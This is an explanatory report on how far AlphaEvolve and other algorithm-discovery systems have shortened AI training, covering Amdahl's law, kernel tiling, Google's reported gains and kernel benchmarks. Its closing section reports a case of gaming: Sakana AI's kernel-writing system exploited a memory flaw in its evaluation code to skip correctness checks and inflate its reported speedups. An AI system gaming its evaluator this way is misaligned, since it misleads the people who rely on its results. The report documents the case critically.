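# How much mathematics and algorithm-discovery systems have sped up AI training

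## How a faster part shortens a training run

A discovery system is an AI system that proposes algorithms or code, scores each proposal with a program, and builds on the best ones. The best known is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in May 2025. Engineers use such systems on problems in mathematics, chip design, logistics and AI training, the long calculation that turns data into a working model. AlphaEvolve's most quoted result in training is a 23% faster program for multiplying matrices, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%.

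Both percentages describe the same improvement. To calculate one from the other, you need to know what share of the training run's time the improved part originally took.

### Where the time goes

Training goes in steps. In each step, the chips run a batch of text through the model, measure how badly it predicted that text (the loss), work backwards to find which way to adjust each of the model's internal numbers (its parameters), and then adjust them. A run repeats this step many times. For example, in *Generalized Tensor Parallelism*, a study from the chipmaker NVIDIA, Fan, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) took 158,900 steps to train a fairly small model on about a trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Since the steps are much alike, a change that shortens each one by 1% shortens the run by about 1%.

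Most of the arithmetic inside a step is matrix multiplication. A model's layers store their parameters as large grids of numbers, and passing text through a layer means multiplying the grid that represents the text by the grid of parameters. AI chips such as NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs have special circuits for this operation. Training also repeats multiplications of the same few shapes. *LM-SimBench* (2026), a benchmark for software that simulates training, includes a profile of a 32-billion-parameter model in which a small set of matrix shapes accounts for most of the time spent on matrix multiplication. A faster program for one of those shapes therefore saves time at every repetition.

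Attention is the operation through which a model relates each token to the others in the same text, and it takes more computation as the text gets longer. Fan and colleagues ran a model of two trillion parameters on sequences from about 8,000 to about a million tokens long, with the same number of tokens in every step. As the sequences got longer, the time spent on matrix multiplications changed by less than 5%, while standard attention rose from 3% to 64% of the GPUs' summed activity. A faster attention program would therefore have little effect on training with the shortest sequences but would greatly speed up training with the longest.

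The rest of a step is spent moving data and waiting. Data moves within each chip, between a large main memory and the circuits that do the arithmetic, and between chips, over slower links. On Google's TPU v5p, main memory delivers 2.5 trillion bytes a second, and the links to neighboring chips carry about a twenty-fifth of that in any one direction, according to *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of the 2025 Google DeepMind textbook *How To Scale Your Model*. Training a large model uses those links constantly because the model doesn't fit on one chip.

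Some of the waiting comes from how engineers divide the model. In one common method, pipeline parallelism, each group of chips, called a stage, holds some of the layers and passes its results to the next, as on an assembly line. The last stage sits idle while the line fills, and the first while it drains. *RPEG* (2026), on the cost of training reasoning models, gives the usual formula. With P stages and m small batches, P − 1 out of every m + P − 1 time slots are idle. With four stages and 16 small batches, that is 3 slots in 19, or about 16%.

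Real runs can do better or worse than the formula predicts. Fan and colleagues tested a pipeline of that size with a refinement that should have cut the idle share to 4.5%, but transfers and waiting took 29% of the first stage's step. The last stage had about 20% more computing to do than the average stage, which slowed the whole pipeline to its speed.

A chip can fetch the next numbers while it multiplies the current ones, so the times of the parts don't add up to the time of the step. *All About Rooflines*, another chapter of the textbook How To Scale Your Model, shows that a step takes at least as long as the longer of computation and communication, and at most their sum. If a step has 10 seconds of arithmetic and 8 seconds of communication that overlap perfectly, it lasts 10 seconds. Halving the communication would then save nothing, and halving the arithmetic would save only 2 seconds,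 because the communication would still take 8. Engineers therefore separate out *exposed* communication, the part during which no computation is going on. In the method that Fan and colleagues propose as a replacement for the pipeline, the two main kinds of exposed communication took 8% and 5% of the step.

### Kernels, tiles and utilization

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on an AI chip. Two kernels can perform the same multiplication at very different speeds, mostly because they handle memory differently.

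The textbook's figures for another Google chip, the TPU v5e, show why. The chip can perform about 197 trillion operations a second and load about 0.82 trillion bytes a second from its main memory, a ratio of about 240 operations per byte. If a kernel performs fewer operations than that for each byte it loads, the arithmetic circuits stand idle part of the time.

Large matrices do not fit into the small, fast memory next to those circuits (on a TPU this memory is about 22 times as fast as the main one). The kernel therefore splits the multiplication into blocks that do fit, a technique called tiling. Block size matters because the kernel has to load the same numbers again for each block that needs them. Suppose a block of the result has *a* rows and *b* columns. For each column of the left matrix and matching row of the right one, the kernel loads *a* + *b* numbers, at two bytes each, and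 performs 2*ab* operations: *ab* multiplications and *ab* additions. That makes *ab*/(*a* + *b*) operations per byte, which is 64 for a block of 128 by 128, far too few for this chip, and 256 for a block of 512 by 512, just enough.

The biggest block isn't always the best choice, because it uses up fast memory that neighboring operations also need and may suit the shape of the matrices badly. In the paper that introduced AlphaEvolve, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) write that a good choice depends on the sizes that the multiplication circuits handle best, the memory around them, any extra operations that engineers have merged into the kernel, and the quirks of the compiler, the software that translates code for the chip. Engineers have traditionally either timed many block sizes again for every new matrix shape, which interrupts research, or written a general rule by hand, which takes deep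 knowledge of the hardware.

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that a training run achieves. The introduction to *How to Scale Your Model* gives the example of a chip that its maker rates at 500 trillion operations a second but that achieves only a tenth of that when moving parameters slows it down. When data arrives fast enough, NVIDIA's H100 and B200 usually reach 80–85% of their advertised peak, and TPUs closer to 95%, according to the chapter on rooflines. A whole training step has lower utilization than its matrix multiplications alone, and *RATrain* (2026), on training with slow links between chips, attributes the gap mainly to attention, synchronization, parameter updates and data movement.

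Utilization ties the time of a run to its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model:

training time = training compute ÷ (number of chips × peak rate per chip × utilization)

In their largest test, Fan and colleagues reached 1,060 trillion operations a second on each of 12,288 GPUs, or about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ a second in total. This rate already accounts for utilization. At that speed, a hypothetical run of 10²⁵ operations would take about nine days, and shortening it by 1% would save about two hours on the whole cluster.

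### How AlphaEvolve searches

AlphaEvolve is well suited to choosing block sizes. The user supplies a seed program and an evaluator, as Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) explain in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*. The seed program is working code with marks around the passages that the system may change. In this case, it would be an existing rule that picks a block size for each matrix shape. The evaluator is a program that checks and scores each candidate. It would run the kernel with the candidate's block sizes on a real chip and return the negative of the running time, so that a higher score means a faster kernel.

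The system then works in rounds, as Novikov and colleagues describe. It draws a parent program from a database of earlier candidates, along with a few others as inspiration. It builds a prompt from their code and scores, instructions, and any background the user has supplied. A large language model returns edits, each specifying a passage to replace and the new text. The system applies the edits to the parent, and the evaluator runs the resulting child, often in stages, starting with tests that need little compute and running heavier ones only on candidates that pass. The system then adds the child and its scores to the database and starts the next round.

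The search gets stuck if the database fills up with near-copies of the current best candidate. To prevent this, AlphaEvolve's database borrows from two older techniques in evolutionary computing. One keeps the best candidate of each of many types, and the other lets several populations develop separately. To test whether building on earlier candidates matters, Novikov and colleagues gave the language model the same initial program every time. Results got markedly worse on both problems they tried, one about matrix multiplication and one about packing spheres. Using only a small language model also worsened results on the matrix problem.

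The 2025 version of AlphaEvolve used two of Google's models, Gemini 2.0 Flash for a large number of quick suggestions and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones. Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent* describes this component of the commercial service as a configurable mixture of the language models on the company's platform. The models are general-purpose, but Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* says the system is not a general-purpose assistant for developers: it needs working code to start from and will not turn a plain-language description into a program. Novikov and colleagues report that the results improve as the underlying model does, so upgrading Gemini improves AlphaEvolve without any redesign of the search.

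The evaluator limits which problems AlphaEvolve can work on. According to Google Cloud's customer guide, *Quantify the optimization target*, the system cannot search on a problem if a person has to judge the solutions. The guide also tells customers to reject any wrong answer, however fast it runs, rather than treat correctness as one score among several. Otherwise the search will find programs that score well without doing the job. For timing, the guide recommends warm-up runs and taking the best of several measurements on the hardware that will run the code.

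It also recommends keeping each evaluation to about ten minutes. Evaluations can take longer, and Novikov and colleagues describe using on the order of 100 hours of computing on a single candidate, spread over many machines. Still, targets that need less computing to evaluate are easier to search. A kernel takes very little time to measure. An evaluator can also train a small model and score that, but nobody can train a frontier model thousands of times to compare thousands of ideas. This kind of search can therefore confirm a faster kernel directly, while a better way of training large models has to be tested at small scale first and then shown to work at large scale.

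### From the part to the whole

The rule that connects a component with the whole is Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who set out the argument in 1967. Call the length of the old run 1. Let *f* be the share of training time that the component takes, and let *s* be its speedup factor, the old running time divided by the new one. Everything outside the component still takes 1 − *f*. The component itself used to take *f* and now takes *f*/*s*. So

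new time = 1 − *f* + *f*/*s*

and the saving is *f* × (1 − 1/*s*). Take an invented component with a 20% share and a speedup factor of 1.5. The new run lasts 0.8 + 0.2/1.5 = 0.933 of the old one, which saves 6.7%. If the component became infinitely fast, the run would still last 0.8, and the saving would be 20%. No amount of cleverness spent on that component can get past this figure.

| Speedup factor of the component | Component's own time saved | Run saved if *f* = 10% | Run saved if *f* = 20% | Run saved if *f* = 50% |
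|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.23 | 18.7% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 9.3% |
| 1.5 | 33.3% | 3.3% | 6.7% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 50% | 5% | 10% | 25% |
| infinite | 100% | 10% | 20% | 50% |

The share *f* in the formula must count only exposed time. A component whose running time is entirely overlapped by another's has an *f* of zero, even if it keeps the chip busy. The share also shrinks as the component gets faster. In the invented example, it falls from 20% of the original run to 14.3% of the shortened one, so a second improvement by the same factor of 1.5 would save only 4.8% of the remaining time.

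The "23% faster" in the first line of the table is ambiguous. It can mean a speedup factor of 1.23, or 23% more work per second, in which case the component needs 1/1.23 = 81.3% of its old time and saves 18.7%. It can also mean a time reduction of 23%, which corresponds to a speedup factor of 1.30. Novikov and colleagues write of a 23% kernel speedup, and Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025), in *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, write that the system sped the kernel up by 23%. The factor of 1.23 is the more natural reading, but neither source gives the calculation that would confirm it.

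The difference between a percentage increase in speed and a percentage reduction in time matters little for small gains but a lot for large ones. A 100% increase in speed halves the time, whereas a 100% reduction in time would leave no time at all. Careful authors report both measures. Fan and colleagues raised the throughput of one model on 256 GPUs from 743 to 944 trillion operations a second per GPU, a speedup factor of 1.27, and in separate profiling runs found the step 20% shorter. A factor of 1.27 implies a 21% reduction, so the two figures agree about as well as separate runs allow.

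Successive gains multiply. If two changes each cut the current running time by 20%, the run takes 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of its original time, a saving of 36% rather than 40%. Expressed as speedup factors, this is 1.25 × 1.25 ≈ 1.56. Multiplying works if each gain is measured on a run that already includes the earlier changes. If two teams each measure their own change against the same old baseline (the earlier code or method used for comparison), multiplying their results can give a badly wrong estimate of the combined speedup.

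Fan and colleagues' software has three mechanisms for fetching parameters before a multiplication needs them. They removed each mechanism separately from a test version of a large model, and throughput fell by 12.2%, 15.7% and 8.3%. If these effects multiplied, removing all three would reduce throughput by 32%, but the actual loss was 19.8%. All three mechanisms reduce the same waiting time, so one can't recover time that another has already recovered.

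### Less time, less arithmetic, cheaper arithmetic

A faster kernel does the same arithmetic in less time, which shows up as higher utilization. The trained model should come out the same, and engineers check that it does. Fan and colleagues compared their method with an older one over the whole trillion-token run and found that the loss on held-out text differed by 0.16% on average.

Speeding up part of a training run is different from reducing the arithmetic needed for the same capability. A better training method or better data can bring a model to a given level of skill with fewer operations. The yearly fall in the training compute needed for a fixed capability is called software progress or, often, algorithmic progress. Fan and colleagues also trained their model with a different optimizer, the procedure that updates the parameters, and saw a lower loss for the same amount of text. They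 caution readers not to credit this to their own method, which only changes how the chips share the work. A new algorithm that multiplies matrices in fewer operations would also save arithmetic, but without changing how the model learns.

Arithmetic can also become cheaper. Hardware price-performance, the computing capacity that a dollar buys, rises when chipmakers offer more operations per second for the same price. The run then costs less, although it needs as many operations as before and may have the same utilization.

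A discovery system can aim at any of these, since an evaluator can time a kernel, train a small model or measure the area of a chip circuit. If chips are the only expense, the three combine in one line:

cost of a run = training compute × price per operation at peak rate ÷ utilization

A 10% cut in training compute, in the price per operation, or in the length of a run on the same chips lowers the cost of training by 10%. Better kernels, scheduling and communication shorten a run by raising utilization, which cannot exceed 100%, so they can make a run that achieves 40% of peak at most 2.5 times as fast. There is no comparable known limit on how far the compute required for a capability or the price per operation can fall.

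## What AlphaEvolve changed in Google's own training and computing

Novikov and colleagues report four engineering results from inside Google. Only one, a new tiling rule for a matrix-multiplication kernel that Google uses to train Gemini, shortened the training of a model. The other three concern attention on chips that run finished models, the assignment of jobs to machines in Google's data centers, and a circuit in a future TPU. Google announced all four together, but their gains can't be added up because they are measures of different things.

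### A new tiling rule for Gemini

Google builds Gemini with JAX, a software library for numerical computing. When engineers want close control over how an operation runs on the chip, they write a kernel in an extension of JAX called Pallas. The kernel in this case multiplies matrices of many shapes, so it needs a tiling heuristic, a rule that takes the shape of the matrices and returns a block size. An invented and much too simple rule would cut the result into blocks of 256 by 512 if the left matrix has fewer than 1,000 rows, and into blocks of 512 by 512 otherwise. A real rule also has to set a third number, the length of the strip the kernel loads along the dimension the two matrices share.

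Google's kernel experts had already written such a rule by hand. To find a better one, Novikov and colleagues automatically collected the shapes that the kernel's users were working with and split them in half. During the search, the evaluator timed every candidate rule on one half, using real TPUs. They used the other half to test whether the winning rule also worked on shapes not used in the search.

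Without that second half, a bad rule could have won unnoticed. A rule is a piece of code, so it could list the best block for each search shape and handle all other shapes poorly. Such a rule would get an excellent score, then perform poorly when a researcher changed the width of a layer.

Wrong answers were less of a concern because a tiling rule only decides how to divide the multiplication into blocks. The kernel computes the same product, apart from rounding, whichever blocks the rule picks, so the evaluator only had to measure running time. Most searches of this kind don't have that protection and can produce fast programs with subtle errors that the tests miss, as InfoQ's *AlphaEvolve generally available* (2026) points out.

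The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule had, and Novikov and colleagues report that this cut Gemini's overall training time by 1%. Google was already using the rule in production when they published.

The 1% gain comes from the tiling rule, which doesn't reduce the amount of arithmetic. AlphaEvolve separately found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications instead of 49, but the tiling rule doesn't use that algorithm. The two results are easy to confuse, and the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge mistakenly credits the 1% to a better matrix-multiplication algorithm.

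### The kernel's share of the run

Amdahl's law also works backwards. If the run became 1% shorter and the speedup factor of the kernel is known, the share *f* of training time that the kernel used to take follows:

*f* = saving ÷ (1 − 1/*s*)

If the 23% is a speedup factor of 1.23, the more natural reading, it cut the kernel's running time by 18.7%, and the 1% saving in Gemini's training time implies that the kernel took 0.01/0.187, or about 5.3%, of that training time. If the 23% is a reduction in the kernel's running time, the share was 0.01/0.23, or about 4.3%. In VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*, Alexander Novikov says that the team optimized the kernel's practical running time by 23%, which fits the second reading better. The difference hardly matters for the training run, because on either reading even an infinitely fast kernel would have made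 it only 4% or 5% shorter.

Rounding causes more uncertainty than the choice between the two readings. Any saving between 0.5% and 1.5% rounds to 1%, and the implied share moves in proportion:

| Reading of "23%" | Share if the run saved 0.5% | Share if it saved 1% | Share if it saved 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speedup factor of 1.23 | 2.7% | 5.3% | 8.0% |
| Time reduction of 23% | 2.2% | 4.3% | 6.5% |

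Another problem is that the 23% is an average across the kernel's inputs, and Novikov and colleagues don't explain how they weighted it. A training run repeats some shapes far more than others. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the kernel had only two shapes, that one took 90% of its time and became 10% faster, and that the other became 36% faster. The plain average is 23%, but the kernel would save only about 11% of its time, so a 1% saving on the run would imply that the kernel's share of the run was about 9%. If the two gains were swapped, the kernel would save about 25% of its time and the implied share would be 4%. So "about 5%" is a rough estimate, and a share of 10% would not be very surprising.

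Novikov and colleagues describe "an important matrix multiplication kernel", one among others, and most of Gemini's multiplications presumably run through different code. That could explain a share as low as 10%, even though matrix multiplication accounts for most of the arithmetic in training. Some of this kernel's time may also overlap with communication, which the calculation can't account for.

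If the kernel became 1.23 times as fast, it now takes about 4.4% of the shortened run, and another speedup by the same factor would save only about 0.8%. Larger gains would have to come from other parts of the training step, which may not be as promising. Novikov told VentureBeat that the team tries to pick critical pieces where a speedup will have as much impact as possible. If it chose well, the 1% saving is one of the better gains available from a single kernel, and multiplying it by the number of kernels in Gemini would overstate the total possible saving.

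### Faster attention, but for inference

The largest percentage improvement among the four results was to FlashAttention, the most common implementation of attention. At Google, FlashAttention is a Pallas kernel wrapped in JAX code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. The XLA compiler translates this code, in several stages, into instructions for a particular chip. The versions in between, called intermediate representations, exist mainly for debugging. People don't normally edit them, and the compiler has already optimized them heavily.

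Novikov and colleagues had AlphaEvolve directly edit the code for an attention kernel and its surrounding code. These edits could have broken the computation, so the evaluator ran each candidate and the original code on the same random inputs and compared the results. Because random inputs can miss rare errors, human experts also confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input. The kernel became 32% faster, and the surrounding code became 15% faster.

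These measurements come from GPUs running a configuration that Google uses for inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. The Gemini tiling rule was for training, and the search for it ran on TPUs. This distinction is plain in the white paper but much easier to miss in the launch post of May 2025. In the post, Novikov and colleagues describe the attention result under the heading "Enhancing AI training and inference", directly after the Gemini result, and give it as "up to" 32.5% for "Transformer-based AI models" in general. A reader of the post alone could reasonably conclude that attention in Gemini's training had become a third faster.

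If a hypothetical training run spent 10% of its time on attention, with none of it overlapping other work, speeding up attention by a factor of 1.32 would save 0.1 × (1 − 1/1.32), or about 2.4% of the run's time. That would be more than twice the Gemini result, and the saving would be larger with very long texts.

The example is generous, though, because the result is for inference, which only passes text forward through the model. Training also works backwards through every layer, using a separate attention computation that this result doesn't speed up. If the forward part were a third of the 10%, and only that part became faster, the saving would fall to 0.8%. An edit to compiler output is also specific to the model configuration and chip that the code was compiled for. Novikov and colleagues suggest that engineers could eventually build such optimizations into compilers for specific uses,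 which would spread the benefit.

### Fitting more jobs onto the same machines

Google's data centers use a system called Borg to assign computing jobs to machines. A machine can run out of memory while many of its processor cores are still free, or the other way round. It then can't accept another job, and engineers call the leftover capacity stranded. Assigning jobs so that little capacity is stranded is a version of the bin-packing problem, which is hard to solve exactly, and Borg has to decide as the jobs arrive.

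Borg therefore ranks the machines that could take a job by a score, and the formula for this score was AlphaEvolve's target. The formula it found is short enough to write out. Let *c* be the processor capacity that the job requires divided by what the machine has free, and let *m* be the same ratio for memory. Then

score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

and Borg prefers the machine with the highest score, subject to its other objectives. The last two terms add up to 2 when *c* and *m* are equal and to more when they differ, so the formula favors machines on which the job would use up processor and memory in equal proportion.

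A hypothetical job needs 4 cores and 16 gigabytes of memory. One machine has 8 cores and 32 gigabytes free, so the ratios of required to free resources are both 0.5, and the score is −3. Another has 5 cores and 64 gigabytes free, so the ratios are 0.8 for cores and 0.25 for memory, and the score is about −4.6. Borg would pick the first machine, which would have 4 cores and 16 gigabytes left for the next job. The second would have had 48 gigabytes left but only one core. The first two terms of the formula raise the scores of machines with more free resources, so a third machine with 40 cores and 160 gigabytes free would beat both, with a score of −2.2.

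An early version of AlphaEvolve started from the formula Google was then using to score machines. It evaluated new formulas in a simulator that replayed historical records of jobs and machines in Google's data centers. Novikov and colleagues then tested the best formula on more recent records that the search had not used, and Google introduced it across the whole fleet. Measurements after the introduction agreed with the simulator and showed that the formula recovers an average of 0.7% of the fleet's computing resources. Google also considered using deep reinforcement learning to train a neural network to score the machines, but preferred AlphaEvolve's formula because it performed better and engineers can read it, debug it and predict its behavior.

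This evidence is stronger than the Gemini result in one respect, because Novikov and colleagues say they measured the effect in operation across the fleet after the change. For Gemini, they give a "corresponding" 1% without explaining whether they timed whole training runs or calculated the figure from the kernel's share.

The 0.7% recovery is weaker evidence about training. In a fleet of 1,000 machines, it is like getting seven more for free. More jobs can run, but a training run already under way doesn't get faster. The formula has terms only for processor capacity and memory, not for the AI chips that do most of the computation in training, and Novikov and colleagues don't break the 0.7% down by type of machine or job. Adding it to the 1% would therefore be a mistake. The launch post describes the recovery as continuous, meaning Google gets the same 0.7% every day. The formula had been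 in use for more than a year by May 2025, and nothing suggests that the percentage grew.

### A circuit that other tools would have fixed

The fourth result concerns the TPU itself. Chip designers use a language such as Verilog to specify how data moves between a circuit's storage elements and what operations happen on the way. Programs called synthesis tools then turn this description into a network of logic gates, removing redundant parts.

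Novikov and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve the Verilog code for an arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix-multiplication unit, aiming to reduce the circuit's area and power consumption. Engineers had already optimized the circuit thoroughly, but AlphaEvolve found a simple rewrite that removed some unnecessary bits. TPU designers checked that the circuit still worked correctly, and Google included the change in an upcoming chip.

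However, the synthesis tools found the same improvement independently, so they would probably have removed those bits from the finished chip anyway. In that case, AlphaEvolve's edit has almost no effect on the chip's speed, size or power. Designers did get the fix earlier, in code they can read. Novikov and colleagues make this point themselves, call the work an early exploration, and give no figure for area or power.

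Later descriptions omit the qualification. In December 2025 Google Cloud told customers that AlphaEvolve had accelerated the design of the next TPUs by discovering more efficient arithmetic circuits, in the plural. In a May 2026 review of their work, Novikov and colleagues quote Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, on a circuit design "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google integrated it into the silicon of its next-generation TPUs. Removing unnecessary bits doesn't sound especially counterintuitive, so Dean may have meant a newer circuit, but the review doesn't make this clear. It also reports that AlphaEvolve has become a regular tool in TPU design, again without giving a figure. Any benefit would be cheaper or faster arithmetic on future chips, and so better hardware price-performance, rather than shorter runs on the chips Google had in 2025.

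In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025), Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, questioned the claim that AlphaEvolve can work in any programming language, because he found no sign of experiments in anything but Python. The Verilog circuit rewrite and the edits to compiler output for FlashAttention answer that doubt, since both are experiments in something other than Python.

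### Months, weeks and days

Google also reports a saving in engineers' time on the Gemini kernel. The white paper describes a reduction from "several months of dedicated engineering effort" to days of automated experiments, while the launch post, published the same week, describes a reduction from weeks of expert effort to days. The two accounts may describe different kernels or a range of cases, and neither includes a count of people or hours.

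Both versions compare human effort with the running time of a search, but leave out the human effort that goes into the search. Someone had to collect the shapes, write the evaluator and check the result. People still choose the problems, design the evaluators, supply the starting solutions and interpret the results, according to a description on the index VoiceRank of an interview that Novikov and a colleague, Matej Balog, gave to the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk. InfoQ also counts building the scoring code as real work. Some of this work is reusable. An evaluator for one tiling rule would need only modest changes for the next chip, so the second search should take fewer hours of human work than the first.

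In discussing AlphaEvolve's mathematical results, Davis asks how much human time each one took, how many attempts the team made with different settings, and how much computing it used, for failures as well as successes. He points out that a system with many settings can need a lot of experience and experimentation before it performs well. His request applies just as well to the engineering results. Novikov and colleagues describe four engineering problems on which AlphaEvolve succeeded but don't mention how many others they tried.

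The value of the saved time depends on what the experts would have done without AlphaEvolve. If they would have found an equally good tiling rule after three more months, AlphaEvolve saved Google 1% of three months of training and freed those experts to work on something else for three months. If they would never have found one, Google keeps the 1% for as long as it uses the kernel. Each generation of chips also needs new rules because its memory and multiplication circuits are different, and if tuning takes days, a new chip can reach good utilization sooner. Novikov and colleagues name this as one of their aims, and over several generations of chips it could matter more than the 1%. Google hasn't published a measurement of it.

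### What Google has added since

The published account of the Gemini result leaves out most of what an outsider would need to check it. Google hasn't disclosed the Gemini model, the training run, the TPU generation, the number of chips, or the hours saved. It hasn't published the kernel's share of training time either, so that has to be inferred from the backwards calculation above. A 1% saving on a 100-day run would be one day, but Google hasn't said how long its run lasted.

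Nor have its later accounts updated the figure. In December 2025, seven months after the launch, Google Cloud repeated the 23%, the 1% and the 0.7% unchanged. The May 2026 review describes AlphaEvolve as a core component of Google's infrastructure and lists several new internal uses, but has no new number for Gemini's training time. Its new figures concern other things:

- Better rules for caches, the fast stores that hold recently used data, took two days to find. Comparable work had previously taken people months.
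- Spanner, a Google database, now writes 20% less data to storage for each unit of data that users ask it to save, thanks to a better rule for merging its files.
- New strategies for compilers reduced the storage that software takes up by nearly 9%.

None of these results measures training speed. The cache result saved engineers' time, and the other two saved storage. The review also mentions work on the building blocks of neural networks and on synthetic data, which is training data generated by software. Either could reduce the compute needed to train a model, which no kernel can do, but the review covers both in a single sentence without figures. The doubled and quadrupled training speeds in the same review are for two customers' own models, at Klarna and Schrödinger. When Google Cloud opened AlphaEvolve to all customers in July 2026, Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius summarized the internal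 uses from the May review but also gave no figure for Gemini.

The absence of a new figure is weak evidence against a dramatic later gain in Gemini's training, and little evidence either way about a series of small ones. Google was willing to publish a 1% gain in 2025, and a much larger one would have been excellent advertising for a product it had just put on sale. But Google also has commercial reasons to keep its training efficiency private, and engineers who use a tool routinely may stop attributing individual gains to it.

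Outside experts were similarly divided when the results came out. In Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*, Mario Krenn of the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light calls the white paper "quite spectacular", while Huan Sun of Ohio State University takes the results "with a grain of salt" until a broader community has tested the system. Simon Frieder, a mathematician at Oxford, expects it to help only with the "narrow slice" of tasks that people can state as problems for code to solve. Kernel tuning and scheduling are clearly such tasks, so his objection is more a reason to expect few such gains than to doubt these. Davis is skeptical about much of the mathematics but finds the production gains impressive, though he cautions that Google has disclosed too little for anyone to evaluate them in depth and that he is not an expert in these areas.

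Sun's condition is now easier to meet, because anyone with a Google Cloud account can try AlphaEvolve on their own code. Those trials can show whether the method works elsewhere, but they can't confirm the 1% figure, since only Google can train Gemini with the old and new tiling rules and compare the times.

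## Results from benchmarks, small training runs and customers

Outside Google's production systems, discovery systems often make code at least twice as fast, whereas AlphaEvolve shortened Gemini's training by 1%. These results are compatible because Google's figure is for a whole training run that already used a kernel its experts had tuned, while most other tests time a single operation, often against untuned code.

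Kernel benchmarks cover many operations, so they can measure how reliably a system writes fast and correct code, but not how much sooner a model would finish training. Small training runs do measure that, but only for models far smaller than those the leading companies sell. Customer results come from code in real use, and the size of the gain depends heavily on how much work had already gone into that code.

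### One kernel, two baselines

*Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) gives an unusually clear example of how the baseline affects a result. Given reference code and timing feedback, the language model Qwen3.7-Max wrote a kernel for a substitute for ordinary attention. The substitute needs less computation because it processes text in chunks and carries a running state from each chunk to the next. The new kernel runs in about 79 microseconds, compared with about 95 for the production kernel, which makes it 1.2 times as fast.

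PyTorch, the software library in which most researchers write their models, can also compile the operation automatically with its torch.compile function. The compiled version takes about 3 milliseconds, and the new kernel is 38 times as fast. A company that already runs the production kernel can speed up the operation only by a factor of 1.2 by switching to the new one.

Many published speedups are measured against an even simpler baseline, PyTorch's default "eager" mode. In this mode, the chip runs a separate kernel for each operation and writes each intermediate result back to its main memory. A kernel that merges several operations avoids those writes and can be several times as fast without any new idea. Engineers who train large models merged the most important operations long ago.

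### How benchmarks score kernels

KernelBench, the standard benchmark in this field, tests whether a system can write a GPU kernel that does the same thing as a given PyTorch operation, but faster. Du, Ge and colleagues (2026) used it in *Kernel-Smith* to test a discovery system from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the chipmaker MetaX. Their evaluator checks that each candidate kernel compiles, compares its output with PyTorch's, and then times it.

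Small kernels are hard to time accurately because their running time fluctuates from one measurement to the next. A search that keeps the fastest of many candidates therefore tends to favor kernels that measured faster than they really are by chance. Du and colleagues warmed up the chip, repeated each measurement, discarded outliers, and replayed a recorded sequence of GPU work so that delays in launching the kernel didn't count. This kept the fluctuations within 1%.

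Du and colleagues trained a language model of 235 billion parameters specifically to improve kernels. Their system, Kernel-Smith, runs this model inside OpenEvolve, an open-source system modeled on AlphaEvolve. After 40 rounds of search on each task, Kernel-Smith's average speedup over eager mode was 3.70x, compared with 3.33x for Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.83x for Gemini 3 Pro in the same loop.

Kernel-Smith's scores varied widely by difficulty, averaging 2.30 on the easy tasks, 7.77 on the medium ones and 1.02 on the hard ones. The scoring rule gives zero to any kernel slower than PyTorch. Kernel-Smith beat PyTorch on 46% of the hard tasks, by an average factor of about 2.2, and scored zero on the rest, which gives the average of 1.02. Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower overall average but scored twice as high on the hard tasks.

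NVIDIA's SOL-ExecBench is closer to current practice. Its 235 problems come from 124 real models and include the backward passes that training needs. Each problem has two reference times, one for PyTorch code that NVIDIA has optimized and one for a perfect kernel running at the limit of the hardware. If *t* is the kernel's time, *b* the baseline's and *h* the hardware limit, then

score = (*b* − *h*) ÷ ((*t* − *h*) + (*b* − *h*))

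A kernel that only matches the baseline scores 0.5, one that reaches the limit scores 1, and an incorrect one scores 0. If the baseline takes 10 microseconds and the limit is 1 microsecond, a kernel that takes 4 microseconds is 2.5 times as fast as the baseline and scores 9/(3 + 9), or 0.75.

On November 11, 2026, a system from Amazon ranked first on all three of the benchmark's public rankings that it had entered. *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes more than a thousand agents, all running Claude Opus 5.5, that write kernels for NVIDIA's B200 chip in parallel. On 209 problems, the kernels were on average 4.40 times as fast as NVIDIA's baseline, using a geometric mean so that a few very large ratios don't dominate the result. One kernel was 1,062 times as fast as its baseline, and two were slower than theirs.

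Qu and colleagues also compared nearly the same set of kernels with torch.compile and got a speedup of 11.2. They attribute the gap partly to their chips' higher clock speed than the benchmark's, which accounts for a factor of about 1.19, and partly to torch.compile, which takes about 2.11 times as long as NVIDIA's baseline. They advise readers to use the lower number.

Even the factor of 4.40 comes from operations with unusually large room for improvement. By NVIDIA's estimates, a perfect kernel would be about 10 times as fast as the baseline on two of the three rankings and 38 times as fast on the third, which covers low-precision arithmetic. The B200 has special circuits and instructions that standard libraries don't yet use for most of these operations. The factor therefore partly reflects how far the chip's software lags behind its hardware. An AI company with its own kernel team would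 have closed some of that gap by hand, at least for the operations that take up most of its training time.

The first 2% of the candidates delivered 81% of the total improvement in score, and after that the search mostly made small refinements. Qu and colleagues conclude that how quickly they could make reliable measurements, rather than the number of agents, limited how far they could scale the search.

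### Kernels that cheat

A flaw in the evaluation code can make a worthless kernel appear to set a speed record. In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced a system that wrote GPU kernels and reported speedups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch. Within days, outside users found problems with some of the fastest kernels. Sakana AI acknowledged that its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check, and said it would revise its results.

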